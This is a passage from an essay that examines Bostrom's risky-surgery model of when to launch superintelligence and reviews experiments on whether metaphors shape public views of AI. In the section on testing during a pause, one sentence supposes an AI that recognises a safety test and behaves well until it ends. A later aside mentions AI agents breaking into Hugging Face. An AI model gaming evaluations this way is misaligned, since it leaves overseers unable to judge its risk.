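This is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, life expectancy would be 140 years, even though nine times out of ten everyone would die immediately. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, x would have to be below about 33%.

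The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40 in the example) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The terms q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after the launch, and they cancel out if they are equal. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case rises from 33% to 67%.

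The figure of 97% is easy to misread. Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter pointed to a footnote that lets x stand for the expected share of people who die. The formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had meant only to show that life expectancy would rise, not to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also thought there might be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from letting technology advance. His reply is fair, but it means a gain in average lifespan cannot by itself justify a launch.

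The limit also depends heavily on how much people value distant years. Under Bostrom's middle assumption, each year counts for 3% less than the one before. With that discount, the limit in the 1,400-year case falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too far away to count for much.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope that it will become safer. Bostrom models this by assuming that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year.

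If the risk that a launch fails is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. But about one person in 40 dies during that year and loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which averages out to a loss of 2 percentage points per person. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses little more than 1, and the best delay is over nine years.

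The exact formula, without discounting, is:

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r equals −ln(1 − g). A negative result means waiting does not help. The table gives some results from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

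| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short delay is enough when research is very fast. When it is very slow, many people would die before it made much difference, so launching immediately is best even at a 50% risk of extinction. That result is fragile, because with the 3% discount the best delay in the same case is 29 years.

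Bostrom then drops the assumption that research makes steady progress. He expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, since they can then test that system instead of its weaker predecessors. After some weeks or months, he expects the easier problems to run out. He therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," in which developers move quickly until such a system exists and then pause, often for months or a few years, before using it widely.

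In another model, developers test the system during the pause and launch it only when the results are good enough. The tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, a difference of 800 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Bostrom also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. An AI that recognised the test and behaved well until it was over would violate this assumption.

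### Whose lives count

Bostrom acknowledges that the paper's main limit is its person-affecting perspective, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He meant to analyse the choice with future generations included, but wrote on the forum that this work "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

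Including future generations can make a much longer delay best. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive. Deaths from old age then no longer count against waiting, because new people are born. The risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best from this perspective if they lower existential risk.

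Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. The forum commenter who raised the footnote also programmed the model and tried a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Launching after about nine years is then best for people now alive, when the risk of extinction is still 32%. By the same formula, waiting 20 years would cut the risk to about 18% and reduce their life expectancy by only about 8%. Many parents would accept that loss for the sake of future grandchildren.

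In the forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct, but that it might be one part of a more complex view, so it was worth working out what it implied. Another critic objected that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and might have left no descendants. Bostrom answered that governments mostly favour their living citizens anyway. The critic replied that favouring living people is very different from not minding if they are the last, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

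The infertility example is persuasive, but it does not show how much weight people give to the future. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. They may still have thought it very bad, whereas Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the loss of future people.

### Whose consent

Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and the patient decides whether to go ahead. Humanity has no similar way to consent to superintelligence, and a developer who launched it would be like a surgeon operating on eight billion people without asking most of them.

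This is one of the main objections from Olle Häggström, the mathematician who later compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. A majority vote would be more legitimate than a decision by one company, but it would still differ from a patient's consent, because a surgeon may not operate on someone who refuses, even if most other people approve.

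Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would ridicule the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom has little direct evidence either. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that old people value the time they have left, which could make them either eager for more time or unwilling to gamble what they have.

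In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that the surgery comparison invites readers to imagine a patient weighing her own wishes, but the calculation resembles a planner deciding for her by adding up years of healthy life. He said the calculation leaves out wishes such as wanting the world to continue, or wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom disagreed, saying that the patient presumably decides in the comparison, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform that decision whoever ought to make it. He also thought the real decision would probably come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

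That answer defends the calculation but not the analogy. People find the surgery comparison reassuring partly because they imagine a patient who has agreed. If the surgeon had operated without asking, they would call it assault even if the operation improved the patient's life expectancy. But a ban on building AI could not have everyone's consent either, because it would impose a choice on people who object, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk.

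Surgery has a single patient, but an AI launch also affects people whose interests conflict. In the modest case, where success adds 20 years to everyone's life, a woman with five years left would gain on average from any launch with a risk below 80%. For a child with 70 years left, the limit is about 22%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that the best date moves closer if policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, but the child would then face a risk that is worth taking only for other people.

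### The missing surgeon

A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many similar operations she has performed and how many of those patients died. Developers have no such record for superintelligence because they have never built it, and they disagree widely about the risk. Bostrom's formulas take the risk and the rate of progress as inputs, so they can't be used to estimate either. If the risk is 99% and research does nothing to lower it, the best choice is never to launch, even under his undiscounted model.

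A good doctor would also ask about other treatments. Several people on the forum complained that Bostrom had made superintelligence look like the only cure for ageing, when ordinary medical research might extend lives with far less danger. Bostrom does consider this possibility in the paper, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results are little help in deciding whether to pursue one first.

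The surgery model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula gives, even for a patient who cares only about herself.

### What people will remember

Häggström calls the person-affecting restriction a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom tell critics of the conclusion that he was only exploring an assumption, while other readers take away the message that AI developers should hurry. Kulveit predicted the same misuse. Bostrom conceded that it was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying on message.

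The paper's wording gives this worry some support. The abstract begins with the unconditional claim that superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, and mentions the person-affecting perspective only in the next sentence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared that abstract in a February post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). In the version on his own website, Bostrom also says it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

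Häggström goes too far, though, when he treats early launch as the paper's outright recommendation. Many of its calculations favour waiting for years, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire but doesn't conclude that nobody should ever pause.

### Whether the two analogies conflict

The bomb analogy is about whether anyone is fit to act, while the surgery analogy is about when acting is worth the risk. Both could fit the same situation, since a patient may badly need an operation when no one offering to perform it is qualified.

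The two analogies conflict about what is lost by refusing. A child who puts down a bomb loses nothing, whereas a patient who refuses surgery may die. The surgery analogy is more accurate on this point, since people are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure. For someone with heart failure, the comparison to a patient with only months to live is close. But humanity as a whole could survive for a very long time without superintelligence, even though each of its members ages and dies, so for the species, building it is closer to elective surgery.

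Bostrom's case for hurrying also relies on developers being able to stop when it matters most, so it is weaker if they are like the children in his earlier analogy. In his models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years once a dangerous system exists. He thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months. A longer pause would need rivals to stop too, or a government to make them. If rivals refused, a developer that had hurried to build the system would have little time to slow down before deploying it.

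## Do such analogies change what people think about AI?

Reading Bostrom's bomb passage might lead someone to start following news about AI, think disaster more likely, or support a ban on superintelligence. These changes in attention, belief about risk and support for a policy can happen separately. For example, someone can think about AI every day and expect it to be harmless, or expect a catastrophe and still oppose every proposed treaty because he thinks nobody could enforce it. Evidence that an analogy has one of these effects is therefore weak evidence that it has the others.

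### Crime as a beast or a virus

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of how they are described. In the best-known test of whether metaphors have this effect, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read a short report about crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions included the same figures, such as a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what they thought the city should do.

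Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Among those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest proposed social reforms such as better schools. The answers matched what people would do about the real thing. When the researchers asked 28 other people how to deal with an actual beast, the answer was to hunt it down and cage or kill it. For an actual virus, it was to find the source and stop the spread.

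Cohen's w, a common measure of this kind of difference, is zero if two groups answer alike. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The published figures give a w of about 0.17, so the metaphor accounts for little of the variation in students' answers. A shift of 18 percentage points could still decide a referendum, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky noted that this shift was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

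They then varied the design, using several hundred online participants in place of students.

| What the researchers did | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Used several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| Used one metaphorical word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Showed the word beforehand, without applying it to crime | 64% | 65% |
| Put the word first and asked what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
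| Put the word last and asked what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The third row shows that the words had an effect only when crime was called a beast or a virus, not when they merely brought hunting or illness to mind. This agrees with Gentner's view that people carry over relations from the familiar case.

The experiments in the last two rows measured attention by recording which subject people wanted to look into next. The metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report, but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read afterwards. If that holds for books, Bostrom's fable of the sparrows, which is in his first pages, would shape a reader's understanding more than the bomb, which is in his last pages. People who quote the bomb passage at the start of an essay put it where it would have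 the most effect. But a book is very different from a paragraph about crime, and fewer than 200 people took part in each of these two experiments.

In the first experiment, only 3% of participants picked out the metaphor as an important influence, and most pointed to the crime figures. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) found the same when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. The crime results are therefore a doubtful guide to Bostrom's analogy. A crowd of children with a bomb is much harder to overlook than the word "virus", and people who notice an attempt to persuade them can resist it.

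### The follow-ups

If people respond differently to two metaphors, the difference alone does not show which metaphor influenced them. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) therefore added a third version of the report, which said only that crime was a problem. They also noticed that other phrases in the text reinforced both metaphors. For example, a city whose defence systems have weakened could be ill or under attack. They wrote further versions without such phrases, and in two of their four experiments they asked about people's preferences both before and after reading.

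They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first had 253 Dutch participants, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. Participants ranked five policies and were scored from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two were enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, by the researchers' own calculation, but the fourth was large enough to detect one.

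Average scores rose after people read the report, whichever version they saw. They went from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American experiment that measured the change. Some of that rise may be sensible, because the first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities and the second was about one city where crime was climbing fast.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch, differently. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (purely reform) to 100 (purely enforcement), 35 people in an earlier survey had placed it at 59, but 242 people in 2014 placed it at 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in a new experiment with 526 people and in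 the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues. They found the effect again when they left neighbourhood watch out and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and better schooling.

Changing how answers are sorted after seeing the results is usually a bad sign, because researchers can often find a way of sorting them that gives the result they want. Here the separate survey gives a reason for the change, and the last experiment does not depend on the new sorting. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but an effect that appears or disappears depending on how neighbourhood watch is classified is much weaker than the "profound influences" that the 2011 paper claimed for metaphors.

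A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it gives a better idea of how large the effect usually is. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, by Brugman, Burgers and Vis, covers experiments on political subjects from 2000 to 2017. It separates metaphors in the wording from metaphors in the underlying idea. A journalist can describe an election with words such as "battle" and "attack", or can treat it as a contest of strategy without using any military terms. The meta-analysis includes only experiments that had a version without the metaphor, so it leaves out the well-known crime experiments of 2011.

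Their meta-analysis and two others found that metaphors make a text more persuasive than literal wording, but the average effect is small and the results vary widely. In some experiments the metaphor had no effect, and in a few it made the text less persuasive. A campaigner cannot predict from this average whether a particular comparison, such as the child with a bomb, will help.

### Wording and content in texts about AI

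Writers often describe AI in words that fit a person, saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that this misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this worry in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), using American adults recruited online between January and May 2026. They edited published articles that took no side on AI into two versions each. For example, in one version nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products.

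Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good or bad for society. The researchers discarded the answers of people who failed a reading test, which left 815 of the original 900.

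Human-like wording made no substantial difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With the two kinds of AI combined, the data favoured "no difference" on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the remaining question, whether AI will teach as well as human teachers.

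Another 97 of the 815 read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the study called the Doomsday packet. These readers did change some of their views, taking a darker view of AI's effect on society and losing some confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for the first shift and 37 for the second.

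The data favoured little or no change in two other views, how much participants blamed developers for harm and whether they expected AI to replace people at work. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to Bostrom's analogy, that humans will lose control of AI. A text can therefore make people gloomier about AI in general without clearly persuading them that AI will escape human control or that developers are to blame for harm.

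Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Steen and colleagues had earlier found that reading a report on crime changed people's opinions, but the choice of metaphor did not. Both findings give reason to doubt that a clever phrase can change public opinion if the content stays the same.

They are weaker evidence about an analogy like Bostrom's, because it also makes claims about the world. Replacing "mechanisms" with "thinking" adds no new reason for concern, but Bostrom's analogy includes the claims that there are many children, that each has a trigger and that no adult will come. It can introduce readers to the idea that one careless developer could endanger everyone, whether or not that idea is true.

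One passage in the Doomsday packet makes a comparison of this kind, warning that AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons" and that the clock is ticking. But nobody read the same articles without that passage, so the experiment cannot show whether the comparison added anything to the effect of the surrounding arguments and examples.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the change in these readers. The questions about safety testing and loss of control were different before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so a difference between the questions could look like a change of mind. The result on AI's effect on society is firmer because it rests on a single general question. Everyone also answered straight after reading, and the experiment did not check whether any alarm lasted even a few days. It also did not measure support for any law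 or treaty.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Some critics of the bomb analogy fear that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of harm today or a source of benefits.

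The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more in the first place. People can apparently become more worried about one danger from AI without becoming less worried about another, so someone who hears that AI may kill everyone can still worry that it will reject her mortgage application.

This is good evidence that individual people's concerns aren't being distracted, but it doesn't settle whether political attention is. A survey respondent can tick "very concerned" beside every danger on the list, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. A committee that devotes its spring hearings to superintelligence may put off a bill on hiring software even if every member cares about both. Testing that would take records of hearings, bills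 and budgets, which an experiment with headlines can't supply.

Warnings also reach people who already have views about AI. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 scenarios from a set of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall.

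In this survey, the public was already more worried than the specialists. The survey measured what each group believes, so it can't show which group is right. Experts know more about AI, but many of them also depend on it for a living. The survey therefore supports neither of two likely readings. Someone who likens AI developers to children will take the result as confirmation, since small children often fail to see how dangerous a thing is, and an expert could answer that people tend to fear what they do not understand.

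### The metaphors people choose for themselves

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked people for their own comparisons, whereas experiments test how people react to one they are given. It surveyed about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and matched the sample to the population by age, sex, education and ethnicity. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like..." with the best metaphor they could think of for how AI works. Nearly 12,000 answers remained after the researchers removed those that ChatGPT seemed to have written.

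They used software to group answers with similar meanings into about 50 clusters, then merged these by hand into 20. The table lists 13 of the 20.

| AI is like | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | Unclear |
| A brain | 10% | Unclear |
| A search engine | 9% | Falling |
| An assistant | 8% | Rising |
| A robot | 8% | Rising |
| A computer | 7% | Falling |
| A genie | 4% | Unclear |
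| A child | 4% | Rising |
| A teacher | 3% | Rising |
| A friend | 2% | Rising |
| An animal | 2% | Unclear |
| A god | 1% | Rising |
| A thief | 0.5% | Unclear |

None of the 20 groups involves a bomb or any other weapon. One does involve a child, but the child is the AI, which learns from the people around it and is pleased with what it produces. People are the parents or teachers here, whereas in Bostrom's analogy they are the children. Anyone who wants to use his analogy with the public may have to replace a more comfortable picture in which the AI is the child.

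A few answers come closer to the warnings in this field. One person compared AI to a tame wolf, which is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", much as Cotra compared it to a lion cub. One participant chose a genie, which resembles Wiener's monkey's paw, because genies can create both good and bad things. But most people who mentioned a genie were thinking of its impressive powers, not of wishes that go wrong.

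Americans may still have thought AI was dangerous. The researchers asked how AI *works*, and comparing it to a bomb doesn't answer that question well, even for someone who expects a catastrophe. They might have received different answers if they had asked what AI will do to the world. The answers also stop in August 2024, almost two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Over the period, the metaphors became more like descriptions of a person. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", and by this measure human-likeness rose by 34%. They also scored warmth (how friendly and well-intentioned the AI seemed) and competence, using software that compared each answer with lists of words people associate with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

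The trend is plausible, since teachers and friends were replacing search engines and computers. The individual scores are less reliable, because the software rated answers such as "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Such errors matter less in an average of a thousand answers than in any single one, provided they don't all lean the same way.

People's metaphors were also linked to their trust in AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors brought this to 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness brought it to 21%. People who called AI a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. The pattern was similar for willingness to use AI, with a total of 18%.

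None of this shows that a metaphor causes trust. An illustrator who believes that an AI company copied her work will call AI a thief and distrust it, and that belief explains both. If someone persuaded her to call it a librarian, she would probably still be angry. Cheng and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause and effect, yet they advise designers to choose metaphors that produce suitable levels of trust, which would work only if metaphors affected trust. They also cite the crime experiments as an established result when explaining why metaphors matter, and leave out the follow-ups that failed to find it.

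Trust in AI also differs from belief about its risks. Someone can trust a chatbot to summarise a letter and still think its successors may be catastrophic.

### Metaphors in the press and in policy debate

Most people get their first impression of AI from journalists. Brauner and colleagues summarise several studies of this coverage. Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined three decades of articles in *The New York Times* and found that interest in AI rose sharply after 2009 and that coverage was more often positive than negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They found more coverage and a more negative tone afterwards, with AI often portrayed as opaque, autonomous and beyond human control.

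These two results do not conflict, because they cover different years. In the second, headlines became gloomier after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the public metaphors that Cheng's team collected became warmer from May 2023. People may have formed their picture of AI by using it, or they might have warmed to it even more if the headlines had been less gloomy. Either way, a count of frightening headlines cannot be used to measure what readers believed.

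The common metaphors in policy debate come from war and racing. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, offers a standard list of frames so that researchers can compare their results. At present, different scholars may label the same passage "war", "conflict" or "battle" and mean the same thing. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database by theme, then checked the groups against 82 studies of political language. This produced 49 frames, including war, journey, machine and family. Some frames have narrower versions, such as race, which is a kind of journey.

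Each frame suggests an attitude to policy. A war has an enemy and ends in victory or defeat, so compromise looks like weakness. A race has a finishing line and rewards speed, so caution looks like losing and attention is drawn away from what happens afterwards. "Arms race" combines the two frames, making rivals enemies as well as competitors. Stone also sees possible benefits in talk of war, which can convey that a matter is grave and unite people behind a response.

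The bomb analogy shows a problem with sorting analogies by theme. The bomb suggests war, while small children in need of an adult suggest family. But Bostrom's children have no enemy, and none of them can win by pressing the button. A researcher who filed the passage under "war" would expect it to make readers hostile to a rival country, when its main lesson is that everyone shares the danger. Under Bartha's and Gentner's accounts of analogy, one would instead sort by relations, such as who can harm whom and what would prevent it.

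Stone classifies metaphors but does not test them on readers. He calls them "highly persuasive", which is a stronger claim than the meta-analyses support. He sorted the metaphors by hand and leaves it to later research to check whether other people would group them the same way.

Scholars may disagree about the power of metaphors partly because they study different ones. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, compared studies that analyse political texts with studies that measure people's responses. The metaphors in the text studies were typically more negative and more extreme. A bomb that kills everyone is an extreme comparison, so experiments with milder ones may underestimate its effect. Scholars who work only from texts may overestimate it, because they choose striking passages and do not measure readers' responses.

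Maas, whose collection of comparisons lists the concerns each one raises, was writing about how metaphors steer law. Laws are made by a small number of people with advisers, party loyalties and time to ask questions, so we learn little from a survey of the public about how a comparison affects them. The survey results might still matter indirectly, if ministers adopt a comparison because they think voters respond to it.

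### Testing the children and the bomb

None of the experiments described here tests the child-and-bomb analogy. A new experiment could test its three elements separately: the hazard, the unfit holder and the weak collective control. All participants would read the same plain account of why some researchers fear superintelligence. Four groups would also read a short comparison with a bomb, with a different holder for each group.

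| | One bomb, one holder | Many holders, each with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Small children | Immaturity alone | Bostrom's version |
| Trained engineers | Neither problem | Weak collective control alone |

A fifth group would read an equally long and vivid description of the catastrophe without any comparison. In the dispute over crime metaphors, Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" is a poor substitute for "beast" because it is duller as well as more literal. Likewise, if the bomb analogy persuaded more readers than a dull paragraph did, nobody could tell whether the comparison or the vivid writing had made the difference.

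The researchers would then measure the three outcomes separately. To measure attention, they could let people choose from articles on AI and other subjects and record which one they opened. For belief, they could ask how likely a catastrophe is, and whether it would still be likely if every developer were careful and well trained. For policy, they could ask whether people prefer a treaty that binds every country or better training and licensing for developers.

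If readers carry over the relations in the analogy to AI, those who read about children should favour training and licences, because the problem is who holds the bomb. Those who read about many triggers should favour the treaty, because one careless holder is enough to set it off. If instead all four bomb groups became equally frightened and favoured the same policies, that would support Barnett's complaint that such comparisons persuade without informing.

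The experiment would need many participants. If half of one group favours a treaty, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in another, or nearly 2,000 people across all five groups. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 55%, which is closer to what the meta-analyses would lead us to expect, they would need about 1,560 in each group, or 7,800 in all. They should also publish beforehand how they will classify each policy, to avoid a later dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch.

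Researchers could put the comparison before the plain account for half the readers and after it for the other half, to test whether it has less effect when it comes last. They could ask everyone the same questions a month later. They could also ask people to retell the comparison in their own words, and count how many still mention more than one child.
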